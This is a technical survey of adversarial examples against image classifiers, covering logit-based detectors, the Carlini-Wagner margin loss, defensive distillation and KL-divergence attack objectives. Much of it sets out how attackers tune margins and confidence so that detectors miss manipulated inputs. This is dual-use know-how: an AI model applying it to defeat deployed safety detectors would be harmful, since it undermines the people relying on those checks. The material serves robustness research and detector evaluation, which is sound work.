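# Adversarial examples that imitate normal logits and confidence to evade detection

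## What logit-based detectors measure

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. In most of the research, the input is a photograph, and each pixel changes by a few percent of its brightness range, which a person barely notices, if at all. Some defences try to make the classifier itself resistant to such changes. Others leave the classifier as it is and add a detector that rejects inputs that look manipulated. Logit-based detectors need the least computation because they use only the scores that the classifier already computes to choose a label. They work because common attacks produce unusual scores, but an attacker who knows about the detector can often make the scores look normal again.

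### Logits, softmax and margin

For every class, a classifier computes a raw score from the input $x$. These scores are the logits, $z(x) = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$ for $K$ classes, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. For example, a classifier with classes A, B and C might give an input the logits (3.81, 1.39, 0.00). Their exponentials are about 45.2, 4.0 and 1.0, which add up to 50.2, so the softmax output is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the confidence is 0.90. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the next largest logit, here 3.81 − 1.39 = 2.42. An input with a margin of zero is on the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the largest logit.

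Logits carry more information than probabilities. Adding 10 to all three logits gives (13.81, 11.39, 10.00) but leaves the softmax output unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) argues that the information about absolute size that softmax discards can help expose errors. Softmax also saturates. If only A's logit rises by 10, the confidence goes from 0.90 to 0.999995, and a further rise of 10 makes no visible difference at four decimal places. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) calls this the masking effect of softmax. In its attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the confidence jumped to 100% after a couple of iterations while the top logit kept rising.

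### How an attack moves the outputs

An attacker alters an input $x$ with true label $y$ to produce $x'$, aiming for a wrong label while keeping the perturbation within a limit, $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker must reach a class $t \ne y$ chosen in advance. The size of the perturbation is usually measured by the L2 norm, which is Euclidean distance, or the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, a common L-infinity limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the pixel range. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) uses this limit in its attacks on a logit-based detector.

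The standard way to find such an $x'$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). For a targeted attack under the L-infinity limit, each step is

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_i - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{x} L(x_i, t)\big)$$

Here $L$ is a loss that falls as the classifier's output moves towards $t$, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_t$. The sign of the gradient shows whether increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and each step moves the pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers it. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then clips every pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. An untargeted attack replaces $t$ with the true label $y$ and the minus sign with a plus, so that each step raises the loss on the true label. Hosseini and colleagues run 50 steps.

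Suppose the input from the example above is an A, and the attacker wants B. The loss starts at $-\ln 0.08 \approx 2.53$. It falls below 0.69 once B has more than half of the probability, but it never reaches zero, because no finite logits give a probability of exactly one. The remaining steps therefore keep widening B's lead long after the label has changed.

This surplus is one of two signs of an ordinary attack, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). PGD tends to produce abnormally high confidence because increasing confidence improves its objective. Attacks that seek the smallest sufficient change, such as the Carlini-Wagner attack, tend to stop abnormally close to the decision boundary, unless the attacker raises the confidence parameter, which sets the target margin. Both tend to produce logits unlike those of ordinary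 images. If ordinary images of B give logits near (1.39, 3.81, 0.00), an image of A that has only just crossed the boundary might give (2.60, 2.61, 0.00), with a margin of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.48. After many steps of PGD, the same image might give (0.00, 15.00, 0.00), with a confidence of 0.9999994.

Attacks that stop at the decision boundary tend to produce examples with low confidence. Aigrain and Detyniecki found an average confidence of 54.0% on examples from DeepFool, which moves an image toward the nearest boundary, compared with 94.8% on correctly classified images.

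Attacks change the absolute size of the logits less consistently. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Aigrain and Detyniecki found a mean top logit of 16.5 for normal images, 10.8 for images attacked with the Basic Iterative Method (BIM, a close relative of PGD) and 3.4 for those attacked with DeepFool. They suspect that an attack can raise the target's probability more easily by lowering the other logits than by raising the target's. But on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a much larger photographic benchmark, *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) reports that PGD made the average logit larger in most cases. Both papers treat the shift as a sign of manipulation, but one found a decrease and the other an increase. A rule about logit size tuned on one dataset and one attack may well fail on another.

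### A substitute for the missing original

Detection would be easy if the defender could compare $z(x')$ with $z(x)$ and see whether the prediction had changed, but the defender receives only $x'$, not the original $x$. When an attacker moves an image of A to the logits (1.39, 3.81, 0.00), an ordinary image of B would give the same logits, so the defender can't tell from them that the image started as an A. Every logit-based detector therefore needs a substitute for the original, and the detectors fall into three kinds according to the substitute they use.

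**Detectors that judge a single output** compare it with what the defender has measured on normal inputs. The simplest flags an input when its confidence is too low. Another uses the energy, which is minus the logarithm of the denominator in the softmax formula. In the running example the energy is about −3.9. If all three logits rise by 10, it falls to about −13.9, while the confidence stays the same. Ozbulak and colleagues put an upper limit on the logit. For each class, they set the limit using the logits of correctly classified training images, at the 75th percentile plus $k$ times the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). With $k = 3$, this rule wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images on any of the datasets and classifiers they tried. Tramèr and colleagues describe a more elaborate detector from 2019 that averages the softmax outputs of training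 inputs in each class. It rejects an input if its own output has a high KL divergence (a measure of difference between distributions) from the average for its predicted class.

**Detectors that compare two outputs** add random noise to the input, or alter it in some other way, then run the classifier again and check whether the logits or the prediction have changed. They assume that the output will stay about the same for a normal input but change for an adversarial one. The running example has a margin of 2.42, so its logits can shift somewhat before its label changes, whereas logits of (2.60, 2.61, 0.00) have a margin of only 0.01, so a very small shift can change the label. One variant alters the classifier instead of the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes a detector that switches off random units of the network, repeats the prediction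 (30 times in the paper's tests) and flags the input if the outputs vary too much.

**Detectors trained on logits** use a small neural network to learn the detection rule. Aigrain and Detyniecki's Introspection-Net has three layers of 128 units, takes a classifier's logits as input and estimates whether its prediction is correct. It was trained on 5,000 normal images and 700 from each of several kinds of problematic input, including adversarial examples from three attacks. Hosseini and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on an input's logits concatenated with its average logits under noise, so the categories of detector overlap. Trained detectors depend on their training data instead of a hand-written rule, which is also a weakness. Aigrain and Detyniecki list the need for adversarial training examples among the main drawbacks of their method.

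In each of these designs, an attacker can target the substitute. The adversarial input only has to fall within the range that the detector accepts for the class $t$. The attacker does not have to restore the original's logits, which would also restore the right label. Tramèr and colleagues reason that an adversarial example evades a detector that tests both noise and confidence if it is at least as robust to noise as an average normal input and no more confident. One direct way to achieve this is logit matching, in which the attacker optimises the input until its logits resemble those of normal inputs of the class it imitates.

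### What the attacker knows

How well a detector appears to perform depends heavily on whether the attacker took it into account. An oblivious attack targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attack is designed around the particular detector. Carlini and Wagner test each defence against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The zero-knowledge attacker is oblivious. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, which is the white-box setting. The attacker between these two knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it but has no copy, so they train a replica and attack that, hoping the attack also works on the original. Some papers also use "white-box" when the attacker has full access to the classifier but ignores the detector, although such an attack is still oblivious to the detector.

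Ozbulak and colleagues call the white-box standard an unfair challenge to the defender, since anyone who knows a defence can design around it. They concede that an attacker can defeat their own logit limit by capping the logits during the optimisation, and they recommend the limit only as a first filter that needs little computation. Hosseini and colleagues defend the standard with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Their position seems sounder for a claim about security, because defenders publish their methods and an attacker needs to find the weakness only once.

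Researchers now largely accept that defences should be tested against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defences whose developers had done this rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke thirteen recent defences, most of which had been tested against adaptive attacks that were too weak. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them.

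### Catches, false alarms and rare attacks

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A true positive rate therefore means little by itself, because a detector that flags every input has a true positive rate of 100%. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) finds that a well-known 2018 detector was evaluated only on adversarial inputs, so the evaluation could not measure its false positive rate.

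Researchers usually fix a detector's false positive rate and then measure what it catches. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, note that many earlier defences used 5%. They report the share of targeted attacks that both reach the chosen label and pass the detector at that setting, rather than the share it catches.

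The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a random normal one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. On CIFAR-10, Aigrain and Detyniecki tested a detector that flags low-confidence inputs. Its AUROC was 95.0% against DeepFool but 14.4% against BIM, far below chance, because BIM's examples had higher confidence than normal images. Introspection-Net reached 97.9% against BIM and 89.0% against DeepFool, though it had been trained on both attacks.

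Adaptive attacks can push a detector's AUROC close to zero. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked confidence and energy detectors directly on three image datasets and measured AUROCs between about 1% and 9%. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detectors caught at most 2.4% of the adversarial examples. If the defender reversed such a detector to flag whatever looks most normal, an adaptive attacker would then target the reversed rule. *GraphRectify* (2026), by the same two researchers, also relies on detector-aware attacks for its final evaluation.

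When attacks are rare, even a 5% false positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 90% of those. It flags 90 adversarial images and 4,995 normal ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms are real. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) traces this argument to a 2000 paper on intrusion detection by Stefan Axelsson and says that security researchers still underrate it. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, illustrate this with artificial data in which one class outnumbers the other by a hundred to one. The ROC curve looks excellent, but most of the alarms are false. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the true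 positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the image service would still get about eleven false alarms for every adversarial image caught, assuming its detector still caught 90% of them.

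## The Carlini-Wagner margin loss and its confidence parameter

An attacker who minimises cross-entropy has little control over how confident the model becomes in the wrong answer. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) instead uses a loss based on the margin between logits, with a parameter, $\kappa$, that lets the attacker set how far the wrong class's logit should exceed the others. The paper targeted defensive distillation, a defence that involves no detector. Hosseini and colleagues later chose the same loss for attacks on a logit-based detector because it works on the logits directly.

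### The optimisation problem

The attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that moves an image $x$ into the target class $t$ while every pixel stays between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Gradient methods can't use the condition "the label is $t$" as it stands, because the label jumps from one class to another with no slope in between. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function $f$ that is zero or negative when the classifier outputs $t$ and positive otherwise. They then minimise the size of the perturbation plus $c$ times this function:

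$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner difference is the largest non-target logit minus the target's logit. In the running example, the image of A has logits (3.81, 1.39, 0.00) and the attacker wants B, so $f$ starts at 2.42. It reaches zero at the decision boundary. With $\kappa = 5$, it keeps falling until B's logit is 5 above the next largest, then stays at −5 even if that gap grows.

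The constant $c$ sets the weight of the label term relative to the size of the perturbation. If it is too small, the label never changes. If it is too large, the label term dominates the first steps, and the size of the perturbation has little effect on them. On MNIST, with $\kappa = 0$, the attack rarely succeeded for $c$ below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations than necessary. The best value is usually the smallest one that works, and a binary search finds it. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of this search, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each variable. In 70% of cases, the smallest working $c$ gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% it gave one within 30%.

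A change of variables keeps the pixels valid. The attack optimises a new variable $w$ and computes each pixel from it:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every $w$ gives a pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping pixels after each step instead can disturb optimisers that use momentum, and clipping inside the objective leaves an out-of-range pixel with no gradient to bring it back. The choice mattered less than these arguments suggest. On MNIST with a random target class, the mean L2 perturbation for the best loss was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

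The finished attack produced much smaller perturbations than earlier attacks. When the attacker could pick the easiest wrong class, the mean L2 size was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool.

### Why the loss uses logits

Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for $f$ on 1,000 random MNIST cases. With random targets and the change of variables, the logit difference succeeded every time with a mean perturbation size of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its perturbations averaged 4.35, about 25% larger. The paper calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven. That is hard to accept if failures count, because three losses that used softmax probabilities without a logarithm succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases.

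Their explanation is that $c$ stays fixed during a run, so the slope of $f$ should stay roughly constant for one value to suit the whole path. They found that the target's logit rose almost linearly (the correlation exceeded 0.9) along the path from the original image to the adversarial one, using 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Softmax bends that line into an S-curve that is nearly flat at the original image and steep near the boundary. They report an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to move the image at the start is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the time it reaches the adversarial example.

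This account fits the probability losses better than it fits cross-entropy. The derivative of $-\log p_t$ with respect to $z_t$ is $-(1-p_t)$, which is close to −1 while the target is still improbable, so a targeted cross-entropy attack starts with a large gradient. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives a different reason for preferring the margin loss. The paper studies systems that combine the outputs of several models, some of them hostile, and uses the Carlini-Wagner loss in its PGD attack because that loss made the attack stronger. It argues that the loss concentrates on the two most likely classes, whereas cross-entropy penalises all classes equally. "Equally" is too strong, since the gradient of cross-entropy weights each rival class by its probability, but cross-entropy does use some of the perturbation on classes that are unlikely to be predicted.

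Cross-entropy has a simpler fault in untargeted attacks, which is that its gradient almost vanishes when the classifier gives the true label a probability close to one. Rounding may then make the gradient exactly zero. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) demonstrates this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with large logits. PGD on cross-entropy was ineffective because the gradient vanished for almost every pixel value, and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much stronger. The margin loss avoids the softmax but, according to the same paper, still depends on the scale of the logits.

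### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, proposed by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, appeared secure because of this fault. Its softmax divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before taking exponentials. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its softmax outputs on the training images. An image of a seven might get 80% for seven and 20% for one. The defender then trains a second network of the same size on these soft labels, again at temperature $T$, and uses it at temperature 1. The defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

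During training, the softmax receives logits divided by $T$, so the network learns to make them about $T$ times larger. At test time the logits are still that large but are no longer divided. In Carlini and Wagner's measurements, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$. Multiplying the running example by 100 gives (381, 139, 0). Class B's probability is then about $10^{-105}$, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so both it and its gradient round to zero. Attacks that took their gradient through the softmax therefore could not make progress.

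The margin loss uses logits directly, without passing them through the softmax. With this loss, the attack succeeded on every image tested against distilled networks, for each of three measures of perturbation size. Using logits isn't enough by itself, since JSMA, an older attack that greedily picks pixels by their effect on the outputs, failed on distilled networks even in its logit version. JSMA's score adds up the changes in the logits of all rival classes, including those with logits too low to affect the label.

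Defensive distillation could be broken without the new loss. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), which came out a month earlier, repaired an existing attack by shrinking the logits before the softmax, and concluded that the distilled network was no more secure than an ordinary one. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) classes the defence as gradient masking, which hides the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, and reports that simpler and earlier attacks also get past it.

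### Two ways of writing kappa

CleverHans, a widely used library of attacks, confusingly calls this parameter "confidence". The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) defines it as the margin between logits that the attack needs to succeed, so a setting of 5 means a lead of five logit units, not a probability of 5%.

At $\kappa = 0$, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, any slight further change to the adversarial example may restore the original label. Saving the image is one such change, since a file stores each pixel as one of 256 brightness levels while the optimiser works with continuous values. A positive $\kappa$ lets the example tolerate some of these changes.

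Later papers often write the loss differently. With $d = \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t$ for the rival's lead, Hosseini and colleagues use $\max(0, d + \kappa)$ where the original has $\max(d, -\kappa)$. The two differ only by a constant:

$$\max(d, -\kappa) + \kappa = \max(d + \kappa, 0)$$

If $\kappa = 5$ and the target leads by 2, then $d = -2$, the original loss is −2, and the later one is 3. If the target leads by 7, they are −5 and 0. The losses differ by 5 in both cases, so they have the same gradients and the same best solutions. However, the original form falls to zero when the label changes, while the later form reaches zero only when the lead reaches $\kappa$. A program that counts an attack as successful when the loss is at most zero will therefore give different results with the two forms.

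### From margin to confidence

Detectors often look at the softmax output, so an attacker needs to know what confidence a given margin produces. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_t}$ gives

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{-(z_t - z_i)}}$$

If the margin is $m$, the runner-up contributes $e^{-m}$ to the sum. Each of the other classes contributes something between zero, when it is far behind, and $e^{-m}$, when it ties with the runner-up. With $K$ classes, the confidence therefore lies in the range

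$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-m}} \;\le\; p_t \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

For ten classes, as in MNIST and CIFAR-10, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

| Margin $m$ | Lowest possible confidence | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2.42 | 0.555 | 0.918 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.993 |
| 50 | $1 - 1.7 \times 10^{-21}$ | $1 - 1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ |

When the margin is small, the confidence depends heavily on the other classes. A margin of 2.42 is compatible with a confidence of 56% or 92%. At large margins, neither the other classes nor the margin itself has much effect on the confidence. Raising the margin from 5 to 50 can add no more than 0.057. Above a margin of about 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence of a ten-class classifier to exactly one, while the logits continue to grow.

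Solving the formula for $\kappa$ gives the margin an attacker needs to get past a minimum confidence. With ten classes, guaranteeing 90% confidence requires a margin of $\ln 81 \approx 4.39$, although 2.20 is enough if only one rival class has a logit close to the highest. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the guarantee requires 9.10.

### A floor and what holds the result near it

The parameter $\kappa$ sets a minimum for the margin but no maximum. The penalty on perturbation size keeps the Carlini-Wagner attack near that minimum. Once the target's logit exceeds every other logit by more than $\kappa$, $f$ is constant and only the penalty has a nonzero gradient. Reducing the penalty moves the image back towards the original until the margin shrinks to $\kappa$, where $f$ starts to counteract the penalty again.

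A simplified case shows how $c$ enters. Suppose that the true class starts with a lead of $m_0$, and that a perturbation of size $r$ changes the gap between the two logits by $g r$, so that the target's margin is $g r - m_0$. Below the floor, the objective is $r^2 - c(g r - m_0)$, which is smallest at $r = cg/2$. If $c$ is less than $2(m_0 + \kappa)/g^2$, the image comes to rest before the margin reaches $\kappa$. For any larger $c$, it comes to rest exactly at $\kappa$, with

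$$r = \frac{m_0 + \kappa}{g}$$

The label already changes at $c = 2m_0/g^2$, so a search that accepts the smallest $c$ that changes the label would return an image close to the boundary regardless of $\kappa$. The search must count a run as a success only if it reaches the full margin, as the CleverHans definition implies. The optimiser may still fail to reach that margin. In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) found that a standard implementation didn't always reach $\kappa$, depending on the number of iterations and other settings, so they imposed the margin as a separate stopping condition.

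PGD with a fixed limit does not penalize the size of perturbations within $\varepsilon$, and nothing reduces the margin once it has passed $\kappa$. With a small $\kappa$ this does little harm, because the gradient becomes zero when the margin exceeds $\kappa$ and the image stops changing, perhaps one step too late. With a large $\kappa$, the margin may never reach $\kappa$ within the limit, so each remaining step can increase it further, much as under cross-entropy, which produces excess confidence. Hosseini and colleagues used $\kappa = 50$ in the baseline attack for their noise-test experiments, far above the margin at which a ten-class classifier's confidence rounds to one.

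Setting $\kappa$ to the margin of a clean image restores the original confidence only if the remaining logits also keep their distances from the top one, because the loss constrains only the gap between the target logit and the next-highest logit. In the three-class example, the clean margin is 2.42, and the attack might end at (1.39, 3.81, 0.00), where B has A's original confidence of 0.90. If C has risen to tie with A, the logits are (1.39, 3.81, 1.39) and the confidence is 0.85. If C has dropped to −10, it is 0.92. These logits are invented, and in a real attack the remaining classes may drift less or more.

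An adversarial example can have normal confidence but abnormal logits. At (0.00, 3.81, 1.39), B has a margin of 2.42 and a confidence of 0.90, but the logits for A and C are swapped. A detector that compares the whole softmax output with the average for class B could detect the swap. At (11.39, 13.81, 10.00), the softmax output matches that average, but each logit is 10 too high, which an upper limit on logit size might detect. An attacker can adjust $\kappa$ to suit a detector that checks only confidence, but the margin loss has no term for the relative sizes of the other logits or for the overall logit level.

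### What a larger margin is for

Attackers without access to the target classifier have a reason to want more margin than a normal image has. They depend on transfer, which is the tendency of adversarial examples made on one classifier to fool another trained for the same task. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, then attacked one and tested the examples on the other. The transfer rate rose about linearly from $\kappa = 0$ to $\kappa = 20$ and then levelled off near 100%. When the second network was defensively distilled at temperature 100, reaching 100% took $\kappa = 40$. They recommended testing any new defence with high-confidence transferred examples, since these can work even when the defence blocks gradients completely.

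At $\kappa = 20$, the confidence on a ten-class problem is already within 0.00000002 of one, so raising $\kappa$ to 40 barely changes the softmax output. It clearly changes the logits, though, and it determined how well the examples transferred to the distilled network. A margin of 20 also requires the absolute values of the logits to sum to at least 20, compared with the average of 5.8 that the paper gives for an ordinary network. An example strong enough to transfer reliably would probably look abnormal to a detector on the network it was made for.

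### The cost in distortion

In the simplified case above, the perturbation grows in proportion to $m_0 + \kappa$. For an image with an initial margin of 2.42, the required perturbation is twice as large at $\kappa = 2.42$ as at $\kappa = 0$, and almost 22 times as large at $\kappa = 50$. Real classifiers are not linear over such distances, so measurements are more reliable than this estimate.

Li and colleagues studied attacks on image forensics networks that detect whether someone has smoothed a photograph with a median filter, resized it or added noise to it. The attacker wants a manipulated image to pass as an original. With only two classes, the margin is the difference between the two logits. For each setting, they attacked 500 grey-scale patches of 128 by 128 pixels and then tested the results on a second network. They report distortion as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where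 higher means less distortion and a drop of 20 decibels means a tenfold increase in the typical pixel error.

The table shows some of their results for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The last column gives the approximate typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, converted from the mean PSNR.

| Task and networks (attacked → tested) | Margin | Transfer rate | Mean PSNR (dB) | Typical pixel change |
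|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter, VGGnet → BSnet | 0 | 8.4% | 69.1 | 0.09 |
| | 12 | 50.6% | 54.6 | 0.47 |
| | 13 | 91.2% | 48.1 | 1.0 |
| Median filter, BSnet → BC+net | 0 | 0.2% | 72.0 | 0.06 |
| | 50 | 56.0% | 52.2 | 0.63 |
| | 100 | 83.6% | 45.2 | 1.4 |
| Resizing, VGGnet → BSnet | 0 | 1.2% | 71.5 | 0.07 |
| | 17 | 40.4% | 36.8 | 3.7 |
| | 19 | 64.4% | 32.2 | 6.3 |
| Resizing, BSnet → BC+net | 0 | 0.4% | 68.3 | 0.10 |
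| | 50 | 82.4% | 45.9 | 1.3 |
| | 100 | 80.4% | 34.0 | 5.1 |

For the median filter, a high transfer rate required a ten- to twenty-fold increase in distortion, which was still only about one brightness level per pixel. Resizing required a larger increase. On VGGnet, the largest margin multiplied the distortion by more than 90, and a third of the examples still did not transfer.

The distortion added per unit of margin varied widely between networks. On BSnet, raising $\kappa$ from 50 to 100 on the median-filter task roughly doubled the distortion, close to what the linear estimate predicts. On VGGnet, raising it from 12 to 13 also roughly doubled the distortion. That change increased the confidence only from 0.999994 to 0.999998, but the transfer rate rose from 51% to 91%. A value of $\kappa$ therefore means little without the scale of the network's logits, and a setting copied from a paper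 on one classifier may be trivial or unreachable on another.

A larger margin didn't always improve transfer. For resizing on BSnet, the transfer rate peaked at 85.2% with a margin of 80 and fell to 80.4% at 100. Li and colleagues suggest that some images had moved so far that they crossed the second network's boundary twice and got their correct label back. When they attacked BC+net and tested on BSnet, also for resizing, the transfer rate never rose much above 20% at any margin within their distortion limit. They attribute this to a nearly vanishing gradient.

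The penalty on size kept distortion lower here too. At the same margin of 13 on VGGnet, the Carlini-Wagner examples had a mean PSNR of 48.1 decibels, against 45.4 for PGD and 42.5 for BIM. PGD's pixel distortion was about a third larger and BIM's nearly twice as large, though their transfer rates were only a few points higher.

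## KL divergence as an attack objective

An attacker who wants the whole softmax output to look normal, and not just the margin, needs a loss that covers every class. The usual choice is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Some attacks maximize the divergence from the original image's output to force an error, while others minimize the divergence from an output that a detector would accept.

### Definition and gradient

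Let $q$ be a reference distribution and $p$ the softmax output for the attacked image. The divergence of $p$ from $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order. For (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), it is 0.40 nats with the first as the reference and 0.59 nats with the second.

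To see what an attack does with this loss, replace $\ln p_i$ with $z_i - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z$ are the attacked image's logits. Since the reference probabilities sum to one,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln q_i - \sum_i q_i z_i + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first sum does not depend on the image. The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, so

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

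The gradient with respect to each class's logit is the attacked probability minus the reference probability. Cross-entropy against the same reference differs from the KL divergence only by the reference's entropy, which is constant, so it has the same gradient, as *Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model* (2023) points out. The targeted cross-entropy of an ordinary attack is the special case in which the reference gives the target class $t$ a probability of one.

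With a reference that isn't one-hot, the attack's gradient can reach zero. Suppose the attacker wants the image of A, with output (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), to produce an output typical of B, (0.08, 0.90, 0.02). The gradient starts at (0.82, −0.82, 0), so a descent step lowers A's logit, raises B's and leaves C's unchanged. The gradient shrinks as the output approaches the reference and vanishes when they match. Targeted cross-entropy starts with nearly the same gradient, (0.90, −0.92, 0.02), but its gradient never reaches zero.

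If the attacker puts the attacked output first instead, the gradient becomes $p_k\,(\ln(p_k/q_k) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q))$. The factor $p_k$ hinders the attack at the start. If B begins with a probability of one in a million, its logit gets almost no push, compared with about 0.90 when the reference comes first. Most of the attacks below put the reference first.

### Pushing the output away

An attack that maximises the KL divergence from the clean output has no stopping point, because the divergence grows without limit as the true label's probability approaches zero. For a confident image, the clean output puts nearly all its probability on the true label, so the attack is close to an untargeted attack on cross-entropy and should produce the same excess confidence. In the running example, the output after many steps of PGD, with logits (0.00, 15.00, 0.00), is 13.4 nats from the clean one.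 Unlike the cross-entropy gradient, the KL gradient is exactly zero at the original image, where $p$ and $q$ are equal, so the attack needs a small random perturbation to start.

Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, tested how much the choice of objective matters to a detector. They attacked classifiers with four objectives, which were cross-entropy on the true label, KL divergence from the clean output, Fisher-Rao distance from the clean output, and Gini impurity. Fisher-Rao distance is another measure of the difference between two distributions, but it cannot exceed $\pi$. Gini impurity needs no reference. In their version it is

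$$1 - \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This is zero when one class has all the probability, and it rises as the output becomes less certain. In the running example, it is 0.10 for the clean image and 0.31 on the decision boundary. An attack that maximises this quantity therefore tends to leave the image near the boundary, while the KL attack moves the image far into another class's region.

They tested five detectors. Three of them, NSS, KD-BU and LID, were trained on adversarial examples, all made with PGD at a single L-infinity limit of about 8/255. NSS uses statistics typical of natural photographs, KD-BU combines the density of a network's internal features with an uncertainty estimate, and LID measures the local dimension of those features. The other two detectors, feature squeezing and MagNet, need only normal images. Feature squeezing compares predictions on an image and a simplified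 copy, while MagNet tries to reconstruct the image.

For each image, they counted a detection only if the detector caught every successful attack of the same norm and size. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 classifier, and its last column averages the worst-case score over the norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

| Detector | KL, L1 | Gini, L1 | KL, L-infinity | Gini, L-infinity | Worst case |
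|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 67.1% | 67.8% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 71.8% |
| KD-BU | 70.0% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 53.7% | 53.0% |
| LID | 69.4% | 88.9% | 79.9% | 71.3% | 64.0% |
| Feature squeezing | 92.9% | 73.5% | 77.5% | 58.2% | 66.4% |
| MagNet | 49.7% | 50.1% | 80.2% | 79.2% | 64.6% |

The L1 columns give the cleanest comparison, because PGD was the only attack in that group and only its objective changed. To catch 95% of the adversarial examples, feature squeezing had to flag 24.9% of normal images when the objective was KL and 67.6% when it was Gini impurity. Its AUROC against cross-entropy was 92.8%, almost the same as against KL, which fits the similarity of the two gradients. Granese and colleagues explain that Gini attacks put images on the decision boundary, where detectors trained only on normal images easily misclassify them as normal.

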